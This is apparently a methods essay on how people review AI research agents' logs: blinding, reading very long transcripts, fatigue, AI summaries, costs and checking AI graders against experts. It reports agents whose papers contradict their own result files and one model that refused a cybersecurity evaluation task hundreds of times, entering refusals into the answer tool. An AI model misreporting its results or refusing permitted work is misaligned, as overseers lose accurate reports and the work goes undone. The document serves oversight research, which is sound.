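The index for the agent runs, 0.32, exceeds both common cut-offs for failed blinding, 0.2 and the more lenient 0.3. But the reviewers also guessed "AI" for 44% of the human files, so much of the 0.32 comes from a general suspicion that everything is AI-made. Adding the index for the human files corrects for this and gives 0.24, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.58. The reviewers may therefore have been able to tell the two kinds of file apart fairly well or not at all. About 140 files of each kind would narrow the margin to 0.2 either way. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise looking at the interval instead of relying on a cut-off.

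They also give a real example from a 2023 US trial, in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer, the specialist who takes ultrasound images, had made an initial interpretation. Across almost 3,500 answers, the index was 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers. The cardiologists did slightly better than chance, but not by enough to matter much. A research log contains far more text, so an index that low would be hard to achieve.

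How the organisers ask reviewers to guess whether a human or an AI did the work also matters. In a surgical trial, Boulind, Avery and colleagues (2011), in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, asked patients who answered "don't know" to guess, and recorded the reasons for every answer. Reasons would be especially useful in a log review. "It mentions a grader" points to a leak that the organisers can fix. If a reviewer writes "It never repeated an experiment", they inferred the author from the quality of the decisions, and the grade may be fair. Reviewers should guess only after locking all their grades, because asking after each file would encourage them to look for clues in the next.

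### What an AI label does to a grade

A blinding index measures whether reviewers could identify the author, but not whether their beliefs about authorship changed their grades. Testing that requires varying who reviewers think produced the same piece of work. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this with literature. They gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, along with GPT-4's versions, and compared three conditions: no labels, correct labels and swapped labels. Both people and models systematically favoured whichever passages were labelled as human-written.

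It is uncertain how far this applies to research logs. Judgments of literary style have no right answer, but a reviewer can calculate whether a gap of 0.2 points supports a conclusion. A label might therefore have little effect on the grade for decision 3 in the invented run and more on the grade for decision 1, the choice of a bold hypothesis. The label could also raise the agent's grades if reviewers expect less of an AI.

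To test whether a "human" or "AI" label affects grades without deceiving anyone, organisers can give half the reviewers the correct label and the other half no label. Swapping the labels would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the work more cleanly, but reviewers may stop believing a "human" label on a log full of AI habits.

### The case against blinding

Reviewers who know that an AI did the work can look for the faults AI systems tend to have. In the ResearchArena study, for example, many of the agents' papers contradicted their own result files. A reviewer who assumes that a careful colleague wrote the paper may never open those files.

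Suppose 30% of AI papers and 3% of human papers misreport a result, and checking a paper for this takes two hours. A reviewer with 20 papers of each kind and 40 hours for these checks can check only half of the papers. A reviewer who knows which papers are by AI can check all 20 of those and will find six misreported results on average. A blinded reviewer who picks 20 of the 40 papers at random will find about 3.3 on average.

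Blinded graders can recover most of this loss if someone who knows who wrote each paper checks the files and gives them the findings as plain facts, such as "the accuracy in the paper does not match the result file". That person should apply the same checks to some of the human runs, or the graders will soon learn that such notes indicate an AI's work.

Blinding can also make the grades less fair to the agent. Reviewers need to see the summaries that the agent worked from, but those summaries reveal that the author was an AI. A compromise is to list what the author, human or AI, had in view at each decision, without saying whether it came from handwritten notes or an automatic summary.

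Authorship may also be part of what people value in some judgments. Hall and Myers suggest this could be true of the quality of research questions in politics, which readers may value partly because a person came up with them. Their data can't show whether readers do, but if so, a blind grade measures only part of what the field cares about.

The value of blinding depends on the purpose of the review. A company that wants to know which of an agent's decisions it can trust needs to find as many faults as possible, so its reviewers should know that they are examining an agent's work. Reviewers need to grade blind to support a claim that agents choose experiments as well as people do. One panel can serve both purposes if its members first grade blind and lock those grades, then learn which runs were the agents' and search them again, adding only faults that they can support with a line from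 the log.

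## Reading very long transcripts, and reviewer fatigue

Blinded or not, reviewers have to find an agent's decisions before they can grade them, and a long run contains more text than anyone can read. The run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed in October 2026 produced about 13 million tokens. It was an attempt at the TabPFN question from the shadow evaluations, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent. If a token is about 0.75 words and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute, reading all of it takes

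13,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 39,000 minutes = 650 hours,

or about 16 working weeks. The lead agent's own share, 11% of the tokens, would take about 70 hours. Both figures are probably too low, because code and tables of results take longer to read than prose.

Teams have given up on unguided reading even for much shorter records. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studies failed search-agent runs averaging 65,100 tokens, 1/200 the length of the TabPFN run. Reading one at the same speed would take a little over three hours, which its team considered far too slow. For *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of agent logs labelled with errors, annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per log, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours.

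### What each way of reading misses

Reviewers therefore have to choose what to read. The table applies six strategies to the invented run about document order.

| Strategy | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish | Everything in the log, in the order the agent met it | Whatever the reader skims past when tired |
| Write-up first | The results that the paper relies on | Choices that the paper omits or presents as planned |
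| Backwards from the conclusion | The single pair of models behind the null result | The early stop at hour 96 |
| Search for known faults | Every mention of "seed" or "error bar" | The repeat that the agent never considered |
| Random samples | Habits, such as training only one pair each time | Most one-off decisions |
| Around budget changes and abandoned branches | The hypothesis dropped at hour 10, and the early stop | Long stretches when the agent should have changed course and didn't |

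*CodeTracer* (2026) has a written protocol for reading a run backwards. The annotator starts from a failed test, finds the step that produced the error and asks which earlier decision led to that step. They repeat this until the earlier steps contain no error. When two annotators independently traced a 15% sample of the runs, they agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. But coding tasks come with a failed test to start from and a reference solution to compare against. A reviewer of research has to choose a claim in the paper and trace that back.

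In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students read 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 steps, and marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. This error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28% of runs. Someone who read only the last few pages would usually have missed it. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In a log review, it would be safer to have two people mark the decision points separately and to grade every point that either of them marked.

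Random sampling is a poor way to find a single bad decision but a good way to estimate how common a fault is. A reviewer who reads 58 of the lead agent's 580 outputs at random has a 10% chance of seeing any particular one. If none of the 58 shows a certain fault, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it occurs in no more than about 5% of all 580.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. It describes a keyword search that missed some cases in which an agent had refused a task. The search terms were "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the models also refused in many other words.

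Events such as budget changes and messages from the human operator are easy to find, but many turn out to be unimportant. In the TabPFN run, 29 of the 57 operator messages had no point within ten steps where the agent moved to a new kind of work. A reasonable plan is to read around these events first, in time order, and then add a random sample. The reviewer would trace the paper's main claims backwards only after locking the grades, because reading backwards shows how the run ended.

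### Why the write-up should come last

Besides revealing how the run ended, the write-up gives the reviewer categories for what is in the log. Passages that fit the paper's account are then easy to accept, and the rest look like digressions. In the invented run, the paper might describe hours 10 to 70 as "a comparison of sorting methods", and a reviewer who has read that will file each training run under this heading. Without it, they might wonder why the agent spent 60 hours comparing ways to sort documents after concluding that their order made no difference.

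An experiment on a different task suggests how strong this effect can be. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers labeled quotations from community discussions by theme. On one set of quotations, the labels chosen by a majority of unaided workers had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81–87%. These workers were no faster, but they felt more confident. An expert reviewer knows more than a crowd worker and may be less swayed, but a polished paper, unlike a list of suggested labels, contains arguments for its account.

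Reviewers still need the write-up to check whether the agent reported its results honestly, but they can do that after grading its decisions.

### Transect, Inspect Scout and Docent

Transect, the software that Pilditch and colleagues describe, turns a long log into a searchable timeline in five steps.

1. Ingest: Transect numbers the outputs of the agent and its sub-agents in order, so that everything else has a place on the same axis. The axis shows order rather than elapsed time.
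2. Select: the user chooses which attempt at the task to analyse. By default, Transect takes the earliest successful one, so reviewers who want a fair picture should choose for themselves.
3. Scan: some scanners copy out recorded facts, such as token counts, operator messages and the moments when the software summarised older history. Others ask a language model to label what the agent was doing.
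4. Store: the results go into tables, along with a record of which model gave which label.
5. Render: Transect draws the timeline and links every label to the turns it came from, so the reviewer can check it against the original text.

The user fixes the list of labels before the analysis, which stops analysts from inventing categories that suit what they hoped to find and lets them compare runs. One list for the TabPFN run had ten research activities, including hypothesising, experiment design, debugging and writing up, plus "other". Claude Opus 4.7, which had also done the research, labelled each of the lead agent's outputs five times and gave the same label every time for 82% of them. It was less consistent about "reflecting" and "evidence interpretation", which are among the activities that matter most for research judgment.

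In both outputs labelled "hypothesising", the agent was planning theory for a detector it had already proposed. Consistent with this, coming up with solutions used about 22,000 of the 14.5 million tokens, or 0.15%, while drafting and reviewing the paper used about three quarters. These counts include new text the models read as well as text they wrote.

A reviewer could use these labels to decide what to skip, but the rest would still be too long to read in full. Skipping the drafting, the reviewing and another 2.2 million tokens of routine engineering leaves about 1.6 million tokens, or 80 hours of reading. It would also leave out the agent's responses to criticism, which included one of the five decisions in the invented run. A reviewer who relies on the labels can also miss short decisions. Transect's built-in scanner for phases of work shows the labelling model only 300 characters of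 each message by default, although the scanner behind the figures above used the full text.

Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that their case study didn't measure how much time Transect saves reviewers, what it causes them to miss, or whether it improves their decisions. They also note that a model can give the same wrong label five times, so checking the labels would require independent human labels. A single run can't show why the agent put so little effort into ideas. It may have preferred easier work, the setup may have hindered it, or the thinking may not appear in the log.

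Transect is built on Inspect Scout, an open-source library that the UK AI Security Institute developed with the company Meridian Labs, according to *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Scout works best for running one well-defined check over thousands of transcripts. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user question transcripts through an AI assistant. That helps when the reviewer doesn't yet know what to look for, but two reviewers who ask different questions may reach different conclusions about the same run. Organisers could use Docent to explore a few practice runs, then settle the questions before the real grading starts.

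### Reading a few transcripts and counting in the rest

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published an early example of combining reading with automatic queries. Nine models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words, and even at that length, reading them all would take about 4,300 hours. The team instead read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles and wrote down anything odd. It then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for phrases, and had a language model label the messages in a subset.

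Reading the transcripts showed that one model often refused to do the task. Counts showed that about 30% of its transcripts ran to some 800 messages, nearly all of them variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It entered most of these refusals into the answer-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score was therefore weak evidence of its skill at the puzzles.

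The team lists several weaknesses in its method. It had no strict protocol for the manual reading, so the notes weren't standardised, and it assumed the language model's labels were accurate when presenting them. Refusals are also easy to find because a model tends to repeat the same few phrases. Dropping a hypothesis too early has no standard wording, so reviewers of research logs would have to rely more on reading.

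### What is known about fatigue

Nobody seems to have measured how reviewers' grades of agent transcripts change as they tire. The closest study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), had 36 people supervise a coding agent as it worked. Each did six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one requirement. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

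Participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28% in the first. This doesn't rule out fatigue, because they saw their results at halfway and may have learned from them. Their alertness may also have been short-lived. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though those 11 cases came from only six people.

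Confidence is therefore a poor sign that a reviewer is still paying attention. Time spent on a task may be a better one. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it.

Much larger studies come from breast screening, where specialists read mammograms for hours and cancer is rare. The idea that attention fades on such tasks dates from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Many laboratory experiments have found the same decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues tested for it with data from everyday practice in Norway in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021), and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues did the same in England in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast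 cancer* (2024).

| | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,069,566 women, 360 readers | 2,937,312 readings, 148 radiologists |
| Cancers found | No detectable change over 200 cases | Sensitivity of 88.6% at case 10 and 85.9% at case 150 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 4.66% of all women at the first case, 3.24% at the 200th | 5.4% false alarms at case 10, 4.3% at case 150 |
| Time per case | Mean of 74 seconds, falling to 55 | Median of 35 seconds, falling to 23 |

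In both countries, readers got faster and flagged fewer women as they went on. The two studies differ on whether readers also missed more cancers. The English study is better suited to answering this because it counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, while the Norwegian study counted only those found by screening. Both are observational, though the English study also checked that the pattern held when two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders.

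Attempts to counter fatigue have had little effect on accuracy. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same woman. The trial behind the English data, described in the protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reversed the order for one of them. This made no difference, perhaps because most sessions were short. In *Take a break*, specialists who paused during a two-hour session felt less tired and blinked less than those who didn't, but they were not significantly more accurate.

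These numbers don't apply directly to log review. Reading a mammogram takes about a minute, and fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found, whereas a decision in a log takes much longer to judge and unsound ones are common. The drift in standards is more likely to apply. If a log reviewer's willingness to flag problems fell by the same proportion as the English specialists', a reviewer who called 30% of decisions unsound at the start of a session would call 21% unsound at the end.

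### Setting up the sessions

Drift would be a particular problem in log review because reviewers naturally read in chronological order. If everyone reads a run from start to finish in one sitting, the late decisions always get more lenient grades, and the agent seems to improve over the run. Presenting the decisions in fully random order would fix this but would reveal later events too early. Organisers can instead keep each run in chronological order, but give each reviewer the runs in a different random order and breaks at different points, so that the decision to stop at hour 96 comes early in one person's session and late in another's.

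None of this evidence supports a strict time limit. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the specialists choose. Most of the specialists in that study had been reading for about two hours by the 200th case, so two hours is a sensible maximum for log reviewers until someone measures them directly. In an earlier study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), seven readers flagged more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, so reviewers who are comparing two agents' answers to the same problem should do so without a break in between.

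Hidden repeats can reveal drift as well as separate noise from taste, if each repeated decision appears once early in a session and once late in another. If a reviewer's two grades for the same decision differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a panel needs about 58 repeats to have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.3 points. With only 16 repeats from a single reviewer, the drift would have to be nearly 0.6 points to have the same chance of being detected.

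The reading software should also record which passages each reviewer opened and for how long. Suppose one reviewer calls the decision at hour 10 sound and another calls it unsound. If the first reviewer never opened the agent's warning at hour 9 about the small test, the organisers can show it to them. The record can't prove that someone read a passage carefully, and activity is a poor measure of attention. In the coding study, people who dealt with the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes shifts, rotation between tasks, and watching for reviewers who stop asking for more evidence.

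### Whether AI summaries relieve reviewers or steer them

An AI summary could save a reviewer most of the reading, but it could also determine the grade, even if the reviewer is an expert. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who labelled topics in transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Part of that increase may be an improvement, since the suggestions could have been good. But a shared summary would also make reviewers look more reliable than they are, by raising their agreement with each other. When the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted, all five chose the same labels 38% of the time, up from 8%.

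The effect depends on what the AI shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check AI-written sentences for accuracy. The table covers the cases where the AI assistant was unsure of its verdict.

| What the worker saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
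| The same, plus the assistant's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Quotations helped the workers when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right but misled the workers when it was wrong. After the workers had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the full output with its verdicts and confidence score made them less accurate. Log reviewers are specialists, so they may be more like the practised workers.

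Two of the teams that labelled agent runs used AI help in different ways. For LongRCA Bench, a model wrote factual summaries of each part of a run, without saying what had gone wrong, and annotators had to support every label with the original text. For SearchAuditor, a model proposed the location and type of each error, with an explanation, and annotators checked each proposal and could change or reject it. The second method saves annotators more searching but also influences their judgment more. Because each case had only one annotator, readers can't tell from the labels how strong that influence was.

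Grading before consulting the AI may avoid some of the steering. In a small pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), annotators broke a scientific paper into the earlier advances it depended on. Some drafted their own answer and then used a language model to review it. These annotators agreed with the others about as well as two unaided annotators agreed with each other. The team also found the model useful for checking drafts and wording explanations.

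This suggests that an AI summary of a log should work like an index. It should list what happened and where, link to the original turns, and give no opinion on any decision. Reviewers should grade from the original text and see the AI's opinions, if at all, only after locking their grades. They should also read a random sample of the turns the index leaves out, because otherwise the whole panel will miss any decision missing from the index.

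## Hours and cost per reviewed run

Reading a log can cost more than producing it. The two main agents in the shadow evaluations together used about $2,300 of model credit, and the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. Even at $50 an hour, that time would cost more than $5,000. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of graphics processors, and the hundred hours may include time spent on other runs. Grading the papers took additional time. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because in-depth grading takes an expert days.

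### How long reviewers take

Published times cover very different tasks. These are averages for one person:

- Three annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) spent about nine minutes on each failed run, looking for the decisive error.
- TASTE's researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 short proposals alone and 60 minutes discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal.
- Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) took 20 minutes per log on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. An AI judge had already flagged possible errors for them to check.
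- For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), finding and grading the contradictions between two peer reviews took 30 to 40 minutes.
- Engineers in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) took 68 minutes to compare two evaluations of the same AI agent, with its code and execution traces to hand. Each had first done two hours of training.
- Specialists for *LMR-BENCH* (2025) needed about five hours to annotate a research paper for a coding benchmark, but only ten minutes to grade a piece of code.

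None of these tasks resembles reading the log of a six-day run, so scaling them up by length would be a mistake. They are more useful for estimating single steps, such as grading one decision.

The total cost also depends on how many people do the same work. Four researchers scored each of TASTE's proposals, which comes to 90 hours in total, or nearly an hour for each of the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark. *TRAIL*'s annotators spent two hours on each log, mostly on repeated checking, but this checking changed only about 5% of the labelled steps in the logs the team reports on. The rate may be low because the first labels were good or because people tend to accept an existing label when checking it.

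Labelling each failed run in the first study above took a total of 27.5 minutes across three annotators (84.3 hours for 184 runs). *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly reports this as the time per annotator. Its cost of $9.20 per run, at an assumed $20 an hour, is correct, but multiplying it by three annotators would give three times the true cost.

For AutoResearchEval, three experts labelled 50 runs, and Fei and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to label all 800 by hand. At about 35 minutes per log, the labelling time in TRAIL before any checking, one round would take the three experts a combined 88 hours or so for the 50 runs and 1,400 hours for all 800. Both estimates are probably low, because some of the logs exceed four million characters.

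Grading a full replication of a paper takes even longer. Starace and colleagues found that experts took tens of hours per paper in PaperBench, although their cost comparison assumes 12. The rubrics have 416 requirements on average, so 12 hours would leave less than two minutes for each. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the grading costs $1,200, three times their $400 estimate for an agent's 12-hour run. Their AI judge cost about $66 per paper.

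### How long rubrics take to write

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2,800 hours of human work on a benchmark of 101 questions and 2,593 grading criteria for AI systems that search the web and write long answers. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The paper calls these people experts, but although they had a strong science or engineering background, they were not specialists in each question's subject.

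The total is about 28 hours per question, or 65 minutes per criterion. This includes the time spent writing the questions and may include the time nine annotators spent grading 303 answers.

A PaperBench rubric took "many tens of hours" to produce, including time spent on a page of clarifications from the paper's authors. If that means 60 hours, each requirement took about nine minutes, a seventh of the time per requirement in ResearchRubrics. Part of the gap is probably due to repetition, since 1,815 of the 1,963 requirements in one PaperBench rubric concern whether particular code ran. The two projects are much closer in hours per rubric, so that is the better unit for a budget.

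Using a language model to lengthen a rubric costs little, but may make the rubric worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their criteria, agreement between AI judges and human graders fell from 0.76 to 0.56 (1 is perfect) for one of the systems tested. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to four points on a hundred-point scale. Organisers with a little more to spend on a rubric could start by adding examples.

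### What experts are paid

Among studies that report pay, most hired people who were still in training. *IDRBench* (2025) paid about $18 an hour to students ranging from fourth-year undergraduates to second-year doctoral students. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) paid postgraduates in language processing $30 an hour plus bonuses. In another field, *MedFabric* (2026) paid Americans with biomedical training $50.

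The closest figure for machine learning researchers' pay comes from the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, whose fee for a research proposal works out at about $55 an hour before prizes. That fee was for writing rather than grading. The $100 in PaperBench's estimate is an assumed wage. Experienced specialists at AI companies probably cost more. Authors who grade an agent's paper as part of a collaboration may charge nothing, but their time is still limited.

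*When Reviews Disagree* paid annotators by the hour because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty, and limited them to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. Hourly pay also suits log review, since a flat fee per run would reward skimming. With the same daily limit, a ten-hour review would take two days.

### A formula for the cost

The cost of reviewing one run is

reviewers × (briefing + reading + decisions × time per decision + discussion) × hourly rate + rubric cost / number of runs.

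The table applies it to a short run of about a hundred steps and to a six-day run.

| | Short run | Six-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 2 | 3 |
| Briefing | 15 min | 1 h |
| Reading | 35 min | 5 h |
| Grading decisions | 5 × 4 min = 20 min | 15 × 8 min = 2 h |
| Discussion | 20 min | 2 h |
| Time per reviewer | 1.5 h | 10 h |
| Reviewers' pay at $100 an hour | $300 | $3,000 |
| Share of a $4,000 rubric | $40 (100 runs) | $400 (10 runs) |
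| Total | $340 | $3,400 |

Four of these inputs have some basis in published work, and the rest are assumptions. The 35 minutes of reading is TRAIL's speed before checking. The short run's four minutes of discussion per decision matches TASTE's time per proposal. The figure of 15 decisions is the median that Gong and colleagues found in human projects, and $100 is PaperBench's hypothetical rate. Forty hours for the rubric would be too few if each research question needed its own rubric, as PaperBench's papers did.

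Reading time matters most for the six-day run. A reviewer can read about 75,000 words in five hours, less than 1% of what the agents generated in the 13-million-token run. Reading everything the lead agent produced would take each reviewer about 70 hours and raise the reviewers' combined pay from $3,000 to $22,500. Paying $50 an hour would halve every amount in the table, including the cost of the rubric.

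The formula leaves out the cost of preparation, which long runs usually need. If someone other than the reviewers spends ten hours at the same rate finding the decision points and assembling the files, reviewing the six-day run costs another $1,000. This cost doesn't depend on the number of reviewers.

### How many reviewers to assign to each run

With a fixed budget, more reviewers per run means fewer runs. Suppose the organisers want to estimate an agent's average quality as precisely as possible. Let c_t be the cost of a run and c_r the cost of one review. The true quality of runs varies with variance σ_t², and a single reviewer's error has variance σ_r². With n runs and k reviewers for each, the variance of the estimated average is

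(σ_t² + σ_r² / k) / n.

A budget B pays for n = B / (c_t + k × c_r) runs. Substituting this for n gives

(c_t + k × c_r) × (σ_t² + σ_r² / k) / B.

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on k. One is k × c_r × σ_t², which grows with k because extra reviews use up money for runs. The other is c_t × σ_r² / k, which shrinks because extra reviews reduce error. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so

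k = √(c_t σ_r² / (c_r σ_t²)).

A single-review reliability of 0.3, roughly what machine learning conferences achieve, means that σ_t² is 30% of the variance in grades and σ_r² is 70%. For a $3,000 run and a $1,000 review,

k = √((3,000 × 0.7) / (1,000 × 0.3)) = √7 ≈ 2.6,

or three in practice. The next table shows what a budget of $60,000 would buy. The standard error is in units of the standard deviation of single grades.

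| Reviewers per run | Runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.231 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.258 |

Two reviewers do almost as well as three, and seven do no better than one, so the organisers need only rough estimates of the costs and the reliability.

The best number of reviewers per run changes when runs are much cheaper or more expensive than reviews. With PaperBench's costs of $400 for a run and $1,200 for grading, and the same reliability, k is about 0.9, so each run should have one reviewer. Logs that already exist should also have one reviewer each, because those runs cost nothing more. Any preparation done once per run counts towards c_t. For example, if finding the decision points adds $1,000 to the $3,000 run, k rises to about 3.1.

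The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and that reviewers rotate between runs. It applies only to averages, and a verdict on a single run would still need about ten reviewers at this reliability.

### Ways to spend less

**Grading a sample of decisions** saves relatively little time, because the reviewer still has to learn what the run was about. If reviewers of the six-day run grade the three critical decisions and four of the other 12 chosen at random, they save about two of their ten hours. If three of those 12 were unsound, the sample has a 25% chance of missing all three. Sampling would save more time if each decision came with a short file of evidence that a reviewer could understand without reading the rest of the log.

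Organisers can also have several people review only some of the runs. In *Counsel*, all three annotators labelled the first 15 logs, then one person labelled each of the others while a senior annotator checked some of the work. For 100 runs, this takes 130 reviews instead of 300. It works well for averages but leaves most individual runs with one unreliable grade. Agreement was also measured only at the start of the project, so there is no way to tell whether the annotators' standards drifted apart later. Spreading the 15 shared logs over the whole project would fix that without adding reviews.

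**Sending only disputed cases to another reviewer** saves time when verdicts are yes or no. *OSReward* (2026), which collected verdicts on AI agents that operate computers, had three people label every run and sent their disagreements to a further review. The labelling, the further review and a later recheck of hard cases took about 800 hours. Starting with two reviewers and adding a third only when they disagree takes less work. It gives the same verdicts as using three reviewers throughout, because a third vote can't change the majority when the first two agree. If the first two disagree on 20 of 100 decisions, this method takes 220 grades instead of 300.

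Using a third reviewer only for disputed decisions saves less on long runs. If each of 15 decisions has a 20% chance of being disputed, independently of the others, 96% of runs will contain at least one dispute. The third reviewer then needs six hours of briefing and reading to grade an average of three decisions. The organisers also can't tell how often a third reviewer would have disagreed with the first two when they agreed. They could estimate this by including a few undisputed decisions without telling the third reviewer which ones they are. On a five-point scale, a third grade can change the average even when the first two match, so leaving it out can change the result.

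**A first pass by less senior readers** reduces the experts' reading time. Suppose a doctoral student, paid $30 an hour, spends 15 hours marking the decision points in the six-day log and collecting the evidence. If this cuts each expert's reading from five hours to two, the three experts cost $900 less in total. After paying the student $450, the net saving is $450.

The student may overlook a decision, and then none of the experts will see it. The students who labelled failed runs for LongRCA Bench rarely agreed on the exact step, but Zhang and colleagues report that pairs of them agreed 66% of the time on which agent was responsible. The study didn't test experts, who might not have done much better. Still, a student's marks are probably safer as a guide to which parts of the log to read than as a final list of decisions.

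An AI model can also draft labels before people review a run. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did this for coding agents' runs, and two people then read each failed run in full and independently decided on the labels. They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, though starting from the same draft may account for some of the agreement. Because the reviewers still read everything, this method mainly saves the time spent writing labels. It would save little on a six-day run, where most of the cost is reading.

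If one student misses 20% of the decision points, adding a second who works separately would reduce the share missed to 4%, provided their misses are independent. But the second student would also cost $450, which would use up the rest of the saving.

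## AI graders checked against expert grades

Expert grading costs $3,400 for a six-day run, so few teams can afford it for every run. Instead, experts usually grade a small set of runs. The team adjusts an AI grader's instructions on part of that set and tests the grader on the rest. If its grades agree well enough with the experts' grades, the AI grader scores all the other runs, though each of these steps can fail.

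The test is misleading if the team has already used the same runs to adjust the grader. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the grader's instructions on the same 50 yes-or-no decisions, and each version has a true accuracy of 75%. If the versions err independently, the best one will appear to be about 86% accurate by luck alone. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but the team needs fresh runs to measure it.

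Adjustment can also make a grader worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of instructing AI graders on four sets of expert-graded work. The simplest, one rubric in one prompt, did best, cutting the average gap between AI and expert grades by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. Automatic prompt optimisation did worse, often because it tailored the prompt to the machine-written practice answers used for tuning.

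Only one of the four sets resembles a research log. It records AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software, and the grade measures how far the agents got rather than the quality of their choices. The AI graders were also from the GPT-4.1 generation. Better models might gain more from elaborate instructions, but a team should test the plain rubric first.

The expert labels may also be too noisy to test the AI grader against. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time and the AI grader's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. A perfect grader would agree with the labels 80% of the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With 50 decisions, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the team couldn't tell the two graders apart. Having several experts grade each test decision helps more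 than further work on the prompt.

The runs that only the AI grader scores may differ from the ones the experts read. Experts can read more short runs than long ones for the same money, so a team may validate its grader on two-hour runs and then use it on six-day ones. A new research agent may also fail in ways that don't appear in the expert-graded runs. To guard against both problems, the team has to keep sending experts a few new runs, picked at random.

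### The judge in AutoResearchEval

The judge that labelled AutoResearchEval's 800 runs was an agent that used Claude Opus 5 and normally had 90 minutes per run. Fei and colleagues gave it the research agent's log and final files, and it could open them, run code and repeat calculations that needed little compute. It first wrote a long critique, and a second pass matched each problem in the critique to one of the 45 failure patterns.

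The judge must support every problem it reports with evidence a reader can check, such as a log line, a file name or an exact number. Nine further rules come from mistakes that earlier versions made. For example, the judge must not blame the agent for a draft the agent later discarded. It must search the log for each cited paper before accepting that the agent found it. It may credit a self-review only if the agent acted on the findings. It must also check whether the size of a number makes sense. In one run, the agent reported a protein-DNA contact area of 47 square ångströms, where more than 1,000 would be normal, almost certainly because it mixed up its units.

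Human reviewers could adopt most of these rules, but the quota for problems is more doubtful. The judge should find 25 to 40 problems in a normal run. A checking program rejects critiques with too few, and the next attempt must list at least five more. Weak runs with one overwhelming fault can have shorter lists, but a judge working to a quota can hardly report that a run had only three faults.

Fei and colleagues compared the judge with the experts' labels on 50 runs. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in a single reading of the transcript.

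| | Single reading | Judge with files |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the experts' | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Flagged failures that the experts also marked | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Experts' failures that it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| κ for the 45 patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| κ for the four root causes | 0.62 | 0.83 |

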